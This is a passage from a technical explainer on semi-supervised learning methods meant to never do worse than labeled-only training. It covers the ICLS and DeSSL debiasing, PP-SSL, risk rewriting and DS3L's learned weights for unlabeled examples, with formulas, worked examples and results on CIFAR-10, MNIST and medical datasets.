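ICLS can also do harm when there are fewer labeled examples than features. When Krijthe and Loog gave it ten labeled examples and added unlabeled ones, its error rose at first, peaked when the total number of examples was close to the number of features, and never fully recovered. They could not fully explain this, and used enough labels in their other experiments to avoid it. ICLS also needs more computation as unlabeled data is added, because it solves for one unknown per unlabeled example, whereas ordinary least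 squares solves for one per feature. Krijthe and Loog caution that this may be infeasible for very large sets.

### How many labels unlabeled data can save

A different line of theory concerns how many labels a learner needs to reach a given accuracy on new data. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) gave the semi-supervised learner perfect knowledge of the distribution of inputs, as if it had unlimited unlabeled data, but let it assume nothing about how the labels relate to that distribution.

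The simplest case is a threshold on a line, with points to its left positive and points to its right negative. The labeled examples place the threshold somewhere between the rightmost positive example and the leftmost negative one. A learner that knows the distribution can split this gap so that half of its probability lies on each side, which roughly halves the worst possible error. To reach an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, 300 labels are enough without unlabeled data and 185 with it. The ratio of these label counts approaches two as the required confidence rises, and for smooth distributions no semi-supervised method can do substantially better in the worst case.

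Clusters and gaps in the data don't change this. Stretching the line in some places and squeezing it in others can turn any smooth distribution into a uniform one while keeping every threshold a threshold. In the worst case, a dataset with two clear clusters is therefore exactly as hard to learn from as one with no structure. Ben-David and colleagues proved a similar constant-factor limit for noisy labels and conjectured that, for any family of classifiers, unlabeled data never reduce the number of labeled examples needed by more than a constant factor.

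The conjecture was partly right. Mey and Loog recount that Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi proved a version of it in 2013 for noise-free labels and families with a finite VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way. Their version allows the labeled-only learner twice as many errors, and the factor by which it needs more labels can grow with the VC dimension and, slowly, with the required accuracy. Golovnev and colleagues later found cases where this factor is about as large as the VC dimension, so a "constant" saving can be very large.

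Darnstädt and colleagues found a counterexample with infinite VC dimension. The inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and each classifier in the family uses only one position. From unlabeled strings, the learner can find the positions that are almost always zero and discard the classifiers that use them. The task is learnable with enough unlabeled data, but no finite number of labels alone is enough for all the distributions in the example. In 2020, Mey and Loog listed the case of noisy labels and finite VC dimension as open.

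### Weaker guarantees

Neither set of limits applies to a method that can rule out some labelings in advance. S4VM does this with its low-density assumption. For ICLS, Krijthe and Loog suggest the milder step of excluding labelings whose class proportions are very unlikely given the labeled examples. This would probably keep the oracle in the set and could increase the gains, at a small risk of harm.

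An assumption can mislead even when it seems to fit. Ben-David and colleagues describe two classes that each form a single bell-shaped cluster, one wider than the other. A boundary through the point of lowest density between them has an error of 21%, compared with 17% for the best boundary.

Another option is a weaker guarantee than safety on every dataset. Krijthe and Loog point out that a method might still beat the baseline in expectation. Mey and Loog describe an asymptotic result by Sokolovska, Cappé and Yvon, who reweighted the labeled examples to match the known distribution of inputs. With enough labels, their estimate of a logistic regression's weights varies no more than the usual estimate, and it varies less only if the model is wrong. DeSSL, the subject of the next section, also has a variance guarantee. Such results are compatible with the impossibility theorem because they allow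 a method to do worse than the baseline on an individual dataset.

### What the theorem implies for deep networks

Krijthe and Loog consider linear classifiers to keep the exposition simple, but most of their argument for decreasing losses does not depend on linearity. If a semi-supervised method changes a neural network's class probabilities for an unlabeled image, at least one class becomes less probable, and the cross-entropy rises if that class is the true one. Any change to the network's predicted probabilities on the unlabeled data therefore increases the loss under some labeling of that data.

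The first step of the proof is harder to extend to neural networks, because it requires the baseline to minimize the objective on the labeled examples, and network training usually stops short of a minimum. A semi-supervised network might then fit the labeled examples better than the baseline, and this gain could outweigh small losses on the unlabeled ones. The theorem therefore does not strictly rule out a safe deep method. But longer or better training on the labeled examples alone might bring the same gain.

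The quadratic exception offers little help here because it depends on scores that can exceed 1, and probabilities never do. If a network applies the squared loss to its output probabilities, raising the probability of the correct class always lowers the loss, as with cross-entropy.

The theorem proves only that a harmful labeling exists, which does not imply that deep methods will usually do harm. The true labels may be nothing like that labeling, as FixMatch's results on CIFAR-10 suggest. The criterion also assumes that every unlabeled example belongs to one of the seen classes. If those classes are six animals, an image of a truck has no correct label, so its loss is undefined under every labeling. For data with unseen classes, safety has to be defined differently, for example by accuracy on new images of the seen classes.

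## DeSSL: removing the bias that unlabeled data adds

A training objective estimates the true risk from a finite sample. The labeled-only baseline's estimate is right on average, but adding a term for the unlabeled data usually biases it. In *Don't Fear the Unlabelled*, Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei (2022) proposed DeSSL, short for debiased semi-supervised learning. It keeps the unlabeled term and subtracts the same term computed on the labeled data, which removes the bias. With a suitable weight, the estimate also varies less from sample to sample than the baseline's.

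Schmutz and colleagues call a method safe if its theoretical guarantees are similar to or stronger than the baseline's. This definition is looser than S4VM's.

### The bias in the usual objective

Let L(θ; x, y) be the loss on a labeled example for a model with weights θ, and let H(θ; x) be the unsupervised term for one example, such as its pseudo-label loss. With nₗ labeled and nᵤ unlabeled examples, the usual objective is

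R_SSL(θ) = (1/nₗ) Σ L(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/nᵤ) Σ H(θ; xⱼ)

where the first sum runs over the labeled examples and the second over the unlabeled ones. Averaged over many random samples, the first term equals the true risk R(θ) and the second equals λE[H]. The objective therefore estimates R(θ) + λE[H], and more data only makes it a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Schmutz and colleagues contrast this with ordinary regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, whose influence fades as the data grow. Most semi-supervised methods choose λ without regard to the amount of data.

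A small calculation shows the harm. Suppose 60% of a group of similar inputs belong to the class +, and the model currently gives + a probability of 0.45. The pseudo-label for all of them is −. With λ = 1 and unlimited data, training minimizes

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − p)

The minimum is at p = 0.3, so the model moves further from the truth and stays in the wrong class. If the model had started at 0.55, the pseudo-label would have been + and training would have ended at 0.8, where the model predicts the right class but is overconfident. Without the pseudo-labels, training ends at 0.6 from either starting point.

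Schmutz and colleagues found a similar distortion on a toy dataset with one feature and two overlapping classes. The dataset had 25,000 labeled and 25,000 unlabeled points, so labels were not scarce. The network trained only on labeled data learned the class probabilities correctly. Pseudo-labeling and entropy minimization both underestimated one class's probability where the classes overlapped, and the debiased versions of both methods estimated it correctly.

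### Subtracting the same term on the labeled data

DeSSL changes the objective to

R_DeSSL(θ) = (1/nₗ) Σ L(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/nᵤ) Σ H(θ; xⱼ) − (λ/nₗ) Σ H(θ; xᵢ)

The last sum runs over the labeled examples but ignores their labels. The correction relies on labels being missing completely at random (MCAR), which means that whether an example has a label depends on neither its features nor its class. A clinic satisfies MCAR if it asks a radiologist to label every tenth scan, but not if it labels only the scans that are easy to read. Standard benchmark experiments satisfy MCAR because researchers delete the labels at random.

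Under MCAR, the objective is an unbiased estimate of the risk for any fixed θ and any λ:

1. The labeled and unlabeled examples come from the same distribution.
2. The average of L over the labeled examples therefore has the expected value R(θ).
3. H does not use the label, so its average has the same expected value, E[H], on both sets.
4. The two unsupervised terms contribute +λE[H] and −λE[H], which cancel.

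Statisticians call this kind of correction a control variate. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the average weight of a town's residents and has weighed only 100 of them, but knows the heights of 10,000. If the 100 are taller on average than the rest, their average weight is probably too high, and the researcher can adjust it downward. The adjustment is zero on average, so it adds no bias, and it makes the estimate more precise because height and weight are correlated. In DeSSL, L corresponds to weight and H to height.

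The subtraction also changes what the model learns from each labeled example. With plain pseudo-labels, H equals L whenever the model classifies the example correctly, so the example contributes (1 − λ)L. This weakens the push toward higher confidence, or reverses it if λ is above 1. If the model is wrong, H is the loss for the wrong class, and subtracting it pushes that class's probability down, which counteracts the kind of mistake that pseudo-labels reinforce.

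### How much variance the correction removes

For a fixed θ, the variance of the DeSSL estimate is

Var(L)/nₗ + λ² · n · Var(H)/(nₗnᵤ) − 2λ · Cov(L, H)/nₗ

where n = nₗ + nᵤ. The first term is the labeled-only baseline's variance. The second is the noise that the correction adds, and the third is what it removes when L and H rise and fall together. The total is smallest at

λ_opt = (nᵤ/n) · Cov(L, H)/Var(H)

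At this weight, the variance is the baseline's multiplied by 1 − (nᵤ/n)ρ², where ρ is the correlation between L and H.

With 1,000 labels, 9,000 unlabeled examples and a correlation of 0.6, the factor is 1 − 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.676. The estimate therefore has 67.6% of the baseline's variance, the same as using about 1,480 labels and no unlabeled data. The equivalent number of labels would be only about 1,090 at a correlation of 0.3, and about 3,690 at 0.9. At a correlation of 0.6, collecting more unlabeled examples helps little, because even an unlimited supply leaves 64% of the variance, equivalent to about 1,560 labels.

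If L and H are positively correlated, the variance is below the baseline's for every λ between 0 and 2λ_opt. Beyond that range, the correction adds more noise than it removes. In the same example:

| Weight λ | Variance relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| ½ λ_opt | 76% |
| λ_opt | 68% |
| 2 λ_opt | 100% |
| 3 λ_opt | 197% |

These formulas describe how well the objective estimates the risk of one given model. Training picks the model with the lowest estimated risk on the sample, so the estimate for that model is usually too low, as ordinary training loss is. Schmutz and colleagues therefore also proved two results about the trained weights. As the labeled and unlabeled data grow in a fixed proportion, DeSSL's weights converge to the best ones, and for some range of λ they vary less around them than the baseline's do. The second result requires L and H to be smooth functions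 of the weights, which excludes FixMatch because its H jumps when an image crosses the confidence threshold. Both results hold in the limit of infinite data, so we can conclude little from them about a network trained on a few hundred labels.

### Choosing the weight

To get the variance guarantee, a user has to know roughly where λ_opt lies. Estimating it requires the covariance between L and H, and L is known only for the labeled examples. Schmutz and colleagues tried this with few labels and got extremely unstable results. The optimum also changes with θ, so it would have to be recomputed at every training step. Computing it from the training labels also makes the risk estimate biased again, because λ then depends on the same data as the rest of the objective.

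On CIFAR-10, the optimal λ was 1.67 for entropy minimization, 31.16 for pseudo-labeling and 0.66 for FixMatch, but computing these values required the test labels, which nobody would have in practice. Weights up to about 3.3, 62 and 1.3, respectively, would then reduce variance. FixMatch's usual λ of 1 is within its range, but the optimum differs by a factor of nearly 50 between methods, and a user with a new dataset has no reliable way to check whether a chosen λ is within range.

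DeSSL adds little computation. It adds no layers or second network, only the unsupervised term on the labeled batch. A FixMatch step with 64 labeled and 448 unlabeled images passes 960 altered copies through the network. The correction also needs a heavily distorted copy of each labeled image, which adds 64 copies, or about 7%.

### What the experiments found

In the first attempt to debias FixMatch, training was very unstable and the models did much worse than the labeled-only baseline. Schmutz and colleagues attributed this to a weak correlation between L and H, because FixMatch computes the labeled loss on lightly altered images and the unlabeled loss on heavily distorted ones. They changed the labeled loss to use an equal mix of both kinds of image, then debiased this modified FixMatch with λ = ½ and called the result DeFixmatch.

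The table compares the methods' accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, averaged over five splits of the data, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with 10,000 labels and a single split. The labeled-only baseline also uses heavily distorted copies of the images.

| | Labeled only | Modified FixMatch | DeFixmatch | Original FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all classes | 87.3% | 93.9% | 95.4% | 95.5% |
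| CIFAR-10, worst class | 70.1% | 82.3% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100, all classes | 62.6% | 69.3% | 71.2% | 71.9% |
| CIFAR-100, worst class | 28% | 23% | 31% | 29% |

On CIFAR-100, the modified FixMatch raised average accuracy from 62.6% to 69.3% but lowered accuracy on the worst class from 28% to 23%. DeFixmatch raised both figures. A method can therefore beat the baseline on average and still do worse on some classes, which is an example of the wider problem of unequal effects across groups. The CIFAR-100 evidence is weak, though, because each class has only 100 test images, so a five-point difference is five images in one run.

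The original FixMatch, which has no correction, is the stronger baseline. It matches DeFixmatch on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeds its average on CIFAR-100. Much of the gain from debiasing only recovered accuracy lost when Schmutz and colleagues changed the labeled loss. The experiment still shows that a network can benefit from unlabeled images using an objective with an unbiasedness guarantee, with little or no drop in accuracy.

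DermaMNIST, a set of small skin-lesion images in which one class dominates, gives clearer evidence that debiasing prevents harm. With 1,000 labels, overall accuracy was close to 69% for the labeled-only baseline, pseudo-labeling and debiased pseudo-labeling. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy of each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones, was 26.9% for the baseline, 22.0% for pseudo-labeling and 28.8% for the debiased version. Too many of the pseudo-labels had come from the dominant class, which reduced accuracy on the rare classes with little effect on overall accuracy.

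Schmutz and colleagues ran the same comparison on four other small medical datasets, with λ fixed at 1. Debiased pseudo-labeling had higher average accuracy than the baseline on three of them. On the fourth, a set of blood-cell images, it averaged 83.7% against the baseline's 84.1%. That difference is within the experiment's margin of error, but a guarantee about variance does not rule out such a drop.

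In other tests, debiasing made little difference to accuracy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with well-separated classes, pseudo-labeling was about as accurate with the correction as without it, but the corrected version was better calibrated, meaning its stated confidence was closer to how often it was right. On CIFAR-10, the correction made pseudo-labeling more accurate only when the weight λ was large, often significantly so at about 10. Three methods based on consistency regularization performed almost the same with and without the correction.

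### Unseen classes bring the bias back

Unseen classes violate MCAR, because a truck has no chance of being labeled when the labels cover only animals. Let m be the mismatch ratio, and let E_seen[H] and E_unseen[H] be the average of H on seen and unseen classes. The unlabeled term now has the expected value λ(1 − m)E_seen[H] + λmE_unseen[H], but the correction still subtracts λE_seen[H]. The objective's expected value becomes

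R(θ) + λm(E_unseen[H] − E_seen[H])

At any given θ, the bias is proportional to the mismatch ratio, and no amount of data removes it. Unlike DeSSL, the labeled-only baseline remains unbiased for the task of sorting animals.

An example using plain pseudo-labeling with λ = 1 and two classifiers shows when this matters. Both classifiers have an average H of 0.2 on animals. Classifier A has a true risk of 0.50 and an average H of 0.8 on trucks, meaning its predictions for them are uncertain. Classifier B has a higher true risk, 0.60, but is more confident about trucks, with an average H of 0.3. The table shows the expected value of the DeSSL objective for each.

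| Mismatch ratio | Classifier A (true risk 0.50) | Classifier B (true risk 0.60) | Lower objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.60 | A |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.61 | A |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.63 | B |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.65 | B |

Once more than 20% of the unlabeled images are trucks, minimizing the objective favors the worse classifier, because the objective rewards confident predictions on trucks. Debiasing doesn't reduce this reward, since the term λmE_unseen[H] has the same weight in the usual objective. At high mismatch, DeSSL adds a second distortion by subtracting more of H on animals than the unlabeled data add, which rewards the model for being less certain about animals.

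Such a bias does not always cause visible harm. On STL-10, where some unlabeled images come from unseen classes, Schmutz and colleagues did include a labeled-only baseline. In one run with 5,000 labels, 800 of them set aside for validation, the baseline reached 88.7% accuracy, their modified FixMatch 92.6% and DeFixmatch 93.2%. They didn't vary the mismatch ratio, and they left data with different distributions to future work. DS3L, covered in the next section, instead learns a weight for each unlabeled example.

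### Prediction-powered training

A later method, PP-SSL, uses the same correction and adjusts λ automatically. Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025), building on prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique for combining a few true labels with many machine predictions. PP-SSL takes its pseudo-labels from a teacher, a model trained beforehand and kept fixed while the new model, the student, learns.

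Each training step computes three gradients, which are the directions in which the student's weights should change. Let g be the gradient from the labeled batch with its true labels, g_f the gradient from the same batch with the teacher's labels, and G_f the gradient from the unlabeled batch with the teacher's labels. The student's weights then follow

g + λ(G_f − g_f)

If both batches come from the same distribution, the bracketed term is zero on average, no matter how poor the teacher is. This is DeSSL's correction applied to gradients.

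PP-SSL's new part is how it tunes λ. The combined gradient is unbiased for any λ, so its expected squared length is the squared length of the true gradient plus the variance. A λ that makes the combined gradient shorter on average therefore lowers its variance. After each step, PP-SSL moves λ a little in the direction that would have shortened the gradient just used, keeping λ between 0 and 1. The new λ is first used in the next step, so it does not depend on the batch it multiplies. This avoids the bias that worried Schmutz and colleagues if every step draws fresh data, as the theory assumes, but in practice training reuses the same few labels many times.

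Shoham and colleagues proved that this tuning achieves the same rate of convergence as the best fixed λ in their analysis. The result covers how fast training approaches a point where the true gradient is near zero, and doesn't guarantee higher accuracy than the baseline. The variance bound behind the result is also loose. The bound approaches four times the labeled-only variance when the teacher is useless. It is still about 9% above the labeled-only variance with ten unlabeled examples per labeled one and a teacher whose errors contribute a quarter as much gradient variance as the labeled data.

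In the experiments, the teacher was usually poor on one part of the data. When estimating age from photographs of faces, with about 700 labels and 16,500 unlabeled images, ordinary pseudo-labeling did worse than the labeled-only baseline if the teacher had seen few examples of one age group. PP-SSL had a lower error than both. Shoham and colleagues also corrupted the images of cats, dogs and deer in CIFAR-10 and trained a linear classifier on features from a pretrained network, with 4,500 labels. Under five types of severe corruption, PP-SSL's overall accuracy ranged from 79.2% to 84.3% and beat the baseline's (66.1% to 82.9%) for every type. PPI++, an earlier method that chooses λ in advance, fell below the baseline for three of the five. On the uncorrupted classes, PP-SSL was 0.2 to 0.6 points below the baseline.

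The largest gain, on a corruption that simulates splashes on the lens, needs some caution. Accuracy on the three corrupted classes rose from 13.9% to 58.1%, although the teacher got only 12.6% right. Lower variance from such a teacher can hardly explain so large a gain. PP-SSL also converged faster than the baseline, which may not have finished training. The teacher had also learned from 5,000 labeled images that the baseline never used, so the comparison does not show whether PP-SSL would beat a model trained on all 9,500 labels.

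Better tuning cannot reduce the variance of an unbiased correction indefinitely. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *ABC-Align* that, unless the true-label and teacher-label gradients are perfectly correlated, the variance has a floor proportional to 1/n for n true labels, however many pseudo-labels are added. This floor is why 64% of the variance remains in the example above. Their method gives the true labels less weight, accepting some bias to reduce the variance. If the squared bias of the teacher's gradient equals the floor, the ideal weights cut the total squared error to half the floor. But the method has to estimate the teacher's bias from the few true labels, and its gradient is no longer right on average.

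Debiasing alone also doesn't guarantee lower variance than the baseline's. For linear regression with many features, *Dependable Exploitation of High-Dimensional Unlabeled Data in an Assumption-Lean Framework* (2026) describes a simple debiased estimator that may be less precise than its labeled-only counterpart, and proposes another that is never less precise. A more general precaution is to keep the labeled-only model as one of the candidates and choose among them on held-out labels. *Prediction-Powered Regression via Calibration* (2026) proves that, for regression, this preserves the labeled-only method's rate of convergence if the number of candidates is fixed and the validation set is about as large as the labeled training set.

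### Risk rewriting

Another way to get an unbiased estimate uses known class proportions instead of pseudo-labels. Suppose 30% of the unlabeled examples are positive, and the average loss is 0.60 when we treat every unlabeled example as negative. That average includes positives with the wrong label, but we can estimate their contribution from the labeled positives. If the labeled positives have an average loss of 1.4 when treated as negative, the unlabeled positives contribute 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42. The remaining 0.18 is the negatives' share of the risk, estimated without any labeled negatives.

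This is the basis of positive-unlabeled learning. Sakai and colleagues (2017) introduced positive-negative-unlabeled (PNU) learning, which averages such an estimate with the ordinary labeled one to reduce the variance. *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (Hirose, Irobe and Kanamori, 2026) extends the idea to more than two classes and derives the lowest variance that any combination of these estimates can reach. For a given classifier and unlimited unlabeled data, the optimal combination never has a higher variance than the labeled-only estimate. The paper also proves a bound on the trained classifier's error that shrinks as the variance falls.

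The method is called distribution-free because it does not require the classes to be close together, well separated or otherwise conveniently arranged. Unlike MCAR, it also allows the labeled data to contain the classes in any proportion. But the labeled examples of each class must still be representative of that class, and the true class proportions must be known. In the example above, assuming 40% positives instead of 30% would reduce the negatives' estimated share of the risk from 0.18 to 0.04. The unlabeled data must also contain only seen classes. If they include trucks, the subtraction leaves the trucks among the negatives.

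With deep networks, the estimate of a class's share of the risk can fall below zero, even though a real loss cannot, and the network overfits. Hirose and colleagues replace negative values with zero. This stabilizes training, but the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased.

The method was compared with a labeled-only baseline on six two-class datasets, each with four label counts from 60 to 200 and 30 repetitions. Its average accuracy was higher than the baseline's in 20 of the 24 cases, equal in one and lower in three. Those three were all on a dataset of credit defaults, where accuracy fell by at most 0.8 points. Pseudo-labeling was less accurate than the baseline in 18 cases, and on the credit data with 30 labels per class it lowered accuracy from 78.6% to 66.3%.

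The results with seven to ten classes were more mixed. The main version of the method, which estimates the best combination from a validation set of 60 or 200 labeled examples, fell below the baseline in 9 of 28 cases, by up to 1.5 points. A simpler version computes the combination without validation labels, using the class proportions and label counts and assuming that the losses vary in the same way in every class. It fell below the baseline in 5 cases, by at most 0.4 points.

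## DS3L: learning a weight for each unlabeled example

DeSSL gives every unlabeled image the same weight, so a truck counts as much as a horse. In 2020, Guo and colleagues proposed DS3L (Deep Safe Semi-Supervised Learning), which learns a separate weight for each unlabeled example. It raises an example's weight if training on that example lowers the loss on the labeled data, and reduces the weight if training on it raises that loss.

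The review *Robust semi-supervised learning in open environments* warns that ordinary methods for detecting out-of-distribution examples typically need a large labeled dataset, which semi-supervised learning lacks. This is an obstacle to the simpler plan of detecting the trucks and deleting them.

### Two nested problems

DS3L trains two models together. One is the classifier h, with parameters θ. The other is a weighting function w, a small neural network with parameters α that takes an unlabeled input and returns its weight. For a given α, the inner problem is to train the classifier:

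θ̂(α) = arg min over θ of [Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + Σ w(xⱼ; α) · Ω(xⱼ; θ)]

The first sum is the loss on the labeled examples. In the second, Ω is an unsupervised term such as a consistency penalty, and each unlabeled example has its own weight w. The solution is the labeled-only baseline if every weight is 0 and an ordinary semi-supervised classifier if every weight is 1.

The outer problem is to choose α so that the trained classifier has the lowest loss on the labels:

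α̂ = arg min over α of Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ; θ̂(α)), yᵢ)

This is bilevel optimization because the outer objective depends on the solution of the inner problem. DS3L uses the same n labeled examples at both levels.

### Alternating between the classifier and the weights

An exact solution would require training a new classifier for every α that the search tries. If each problem takes 500,000 steps, the two together take 250 billion. Guo and colleagues therefore adapted a shortcut from L2RW, an earlier method for reweighting labeled examples, and update both models once in each round:

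1. Draw a batch of labeled examples and a batch of unlabeled ones.
2. Compute the weighted training loss with the current α, and update θ with one gradient step.
3. Compute the labeled loss of the updated classifier.
4. Work out how a small change in α would have changed that loss through step 2, and move α in the direction that lowers it.

Step 4 is possible because the updated θ is an explicit function of α, so standard deep-learning software can differentiate through the update.

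### Why some examples gain weight

The effect of step 4 is easiest to see if each unlabeled example j has a free weight wⱼ. Let g be the gradient of the labeled loss, gⱼ the gradient of example j's unsupervised loss, and η the step size. The classifier's update is

θ′ = θ − η(g + Σ wⱼgⱼ)

By the chain rule, the labeled loss L after the update changes with wⱼ at the rate

∂L(θ′)/∂wⱼ = −η · (g′·gⱼ)

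where g′ is the labeled gradient at θ′, which is close to g if the step is small. When the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive. A higher weight then lowers the labeled loss, so DS3L raises the weight. When they point in opposing directions, it reduces the weight.

In a small example, a classifier has two parameters, the labeled gradient is (1, 0) and the step size is 0.1. Unlabeled example A has the gradient (0.5, 0.2). Its dot product with the labeled gradient is 0.5, so the rate is −0.05 and A's weight rises. Example B has the gradient (−0.4, 0.3). Its dot product is −0.4, so the rate is +0.04 and B's weight falls. The table shows approximately how much one step lowers the labeled loss under different weights.

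| Weight of A | Weight of B | Fall in labeled loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.06 |

DS3L learns a weighting function instead of a separate weight for each image, so its update to α combines these rates over the whole batch. Images that the function represents similarly gain or lose weight together.

The second components of the two gradients, 0.2 and 0.3, do not affect the result because the labeled gradient is zero in that direction. A small change there barely affects the labeled loss. Unlabeled data are most valuable where the labels provide no information, but in those directions the rule cannot distinguish a useful change to the classifier from a harmful one.

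The rule also does not test whether an image belongs to a seen class. A truck image that the classifier takes for a horse can gain weight if the labeled batch contains brown horses that it is unsure about, but loses weight if the batch contains brown dogs that it mistakes for horses. A dog image with a wrong pseudo-label can also lose weight, which is desirable.

### The safeness theorem

The abstract of the DS3L paper describes the result as "never worse than learning from merely labeled data". The theorem behind this claim concerns R̂, the average loss on the labeled training examples. It states that

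R̂(θ̂) ≤ R̂(θ_SL)

where θ̂ is DS3L's classifier and θ_SL is the labeled-only baseline. However, the theorem defines θ_SL as the minimizer of R̂. No classifier with the same architecture can have a lower R̂ than the minimizer, so R̂(θ_SL) ≤ R̂(θ̂) as well. The theorem can therefore hold only as an equality: DS3L fits the labels exactly as well as the baseline does.

If the weighting function can return 0 for every unlabeled example, DS3L can always reproduce the baseline, so an exact solution would achieve this equality. If the baseline is the only minimizer, as Krijthe and Loog assumed in their proof for linear classifiers, equality means that DS3L returns the baseline and the unlabeled data have no effect.

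Deep networks usually have many minimizers. A network with millions of parameters can fit 2,400 labels almost perfectly in many ways. One of these solutions might classify 80% of new images correctly and another 60%, and both would satisfy the theorem. DS3L might also reach a lower labeled loss than a baseline whose training stopped short of the minimum, but that would not show that it does better on new images.

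Guo and colleagues also state that the labeled loss never rises from one step to the next if the loss is smooth enough and its gradients are bounded. These conditions don't seem sufficient, because the algorithm updates the classifier before it corrects the weights. Suppose the only unlabeled example in the calculation above had a weight of 1 and a gradient of (−2, 0). The combined gradient would be (−1, 0), and the step would raise the labeled loss by about 0.1 before the algorithm reduced the example's weight.

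### The bound on new data

A separate theorem does concern the risk on new data. Its printed form has an "arg max" and an inequality that would suit a score to be maximized, so for a risk the direction has to be reversed. It then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk under the learned weighting exceeds the risk under the best possible weighting by at most

[3K + √(4d ln n + 8 ln(2/δ))] / √n

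where d is the number of parameters in α and K limits how fast the loss can change with α. Guo and colleagues note that d is usually in the hundreds, while a deep network has millions of parameters. They conclude that DS3L approaches its optimum faster than supervised deep learning does.

Such a bound could support a safety guarantee. If the weighting function can give every unlabeled example zero weight, the best weighting is at least as good as the baseline, so DS3L's risk could exceed the baseline's by no more than this term. But the term is very large for realistic numbers of labels. With d = 100, 2,400 labels and 95% confidence, it is above 1.1 even without the part that contains K, so the bound allows any outcome when the loss is between 0 and 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 530,000 labels.

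A more basic difficulty is that DS3L uses the labels twice. Guo and colleagues treat the labeled loss as an unbiased estimate of the risk, which is true for a classifier chosen without those labels, but the inner problem trains the classifier on them. A network that memorizes its labels has a labeled loss of zero whatever the weights on the unlabeled data, so minimizing that loss in the outer problem does not favor animals over trucks. The comparison with supervised learning also counts only the d parameters of the weighting function, though DS3L has to learn the network's millions of parameters from the same labels.

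The one-step rule has the same weakness. As the classifier fits the labels, the labeled gradient shrinks toward zero, and the updates to the weights shrink with it. Random shifts and noise added to the images may keep the gradient from vanishing completely.

Using separate labels for the outer problem would avoid this, but it would leave fewer labels for training the classifier. Zhao, Killamsetty and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning with Out of Distribution Data*, adapted an earlier reweighting method, Meta-Weight-Net, to unlabeled data. They note that the adapted method is the same as DS3L, except that it learns the weighting function from a validation set.

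### Experiments on digits and animals

Guo and colleagues tested DS3L on two tasks, each with six seen classes. On MNIST, the seen classes were six of the ten digits, with 60 labels (10 per class) and 30,000 unlabeled images. On CIFAR-10, they used the same six animals and 2,400 labels as Oliver and colleagues, with 20,000 unlabeled images. They used a consistency penalty as the unsupervised term, varied the mismatch ratio, and repeated each experiment five times.

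When the unlabeled data contained no unseen classes, every semi-supervised method on MNIST beat the labeled-only baseline. Once 40% of the unlabeled images came from unseen classes, many existing methods did worse than the baseline on both datasets. DS3L still beat the baseline at mismatch ratios above 60%. It also did so when Guo and colleagues replaced its unsupervised term with those of four other methods.

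These results are much better evidence for DS3L than its safeness theorem, because they measure accuracy on new images. The comparison did not include FixMatch, which appeared the same year. The unlabeled set also had a fixed size, which creates the confound He and colleagues identified in such experiments.

Guo and colleagues also checked whether the learned weights separated seen from unseen classes. They compared the weights with a simple detector, trained on the labeled data, that treats an image as unseen if its highest class probability is low. The table gives each ranking's error, the chance that a random unseen-class image ranks above a random seen-class one, which would be 50% for guessing.

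| Dataset | Mismatch ratio | Class probabilities | DS3L weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| MNIST | 30% | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| MNIST | 60% | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 7.7% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 7.7% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 15.0% | 10.5% |

DS3L ranked the images better at every ratio tested. Since the outer problem doesn't refer to unseen classes, this suggests that images from those classes were less helpful in these experiments. The unseen classes may still have had some influence, because a truck can rank below every animal and still have a positive weight.

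### The cost in training time

DS3L needs no extra labels. It uses the weighting function only during training, and the finished classifier has the same architecture as the baseline. The main drawback is slower training. Guo and colleagues estimate that DS3L takes about three times as long to train as an ordinary semi-supervised method, because each step has to pass through the classifier again to compute the effect of α.

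Killamsetty, Zhao and colleagues (2021) measured almost exactly this ratio in *RETRIEVE*. On a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, VAT, an ordinary consistency method, took 30.2 hours on its own and 88.5 hours with DS3L. They also report that FixMatch takes about four days on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card of the time. Tripling that would mean about 12 days for a single run, and tuning usually takes many runs.

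### Other bilevel methods

Later methods changed what the outer problem adjusts, which labels it uses and how precisely it estimates the effect of a change. Ren, Yeh and Schwing (2020), in *Not All Unlabeled Data are Equal*, gave each unlabeled example its own free weight. Zhao and colleagues grouped similar examples into clusters and learned one weight per cluster. RETRIEVE uses only part of the unlabeled data. For models that predict a number, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Regression with Heteroscedastic Pseudo-Labels*, learned how uncertain each pseudo-label is.

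| Method | What the outer problem adjusts | Labels for the outer problem | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS3L | A weighting function | The training labels | About 3 times normal training |
| Ren and colleagues | One weight per example | 1,024 separate labels | About 0.5 seconds per weight update, every 100 steps |
| Zhao and colleagues | One weight per cluster | A validation set | About 3 times normal training for the cheaper version |
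| RETRIEVE | Which examples to keep | The training labels | About a fifth of DS3L's time |
| Sun and colleagues | The uncertainty of each pseudo-label | A second batch of training labels | About 10% more time per step |

### Influence functions

The one-step rule estimates how a weight affects the labeled loss after a single training step. Ren and colleagues instead estimated the effect after the classifier has fully adjusted to the new weight. They used the influence function, a tool from statistics that measures how much a fitted model depends on one training example. For an unlabeled example u with weight λᵤ, the validation loss changes at the rate

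∂L_V/∂λᵤ = −g_V · (H⁻¹gᵤ)

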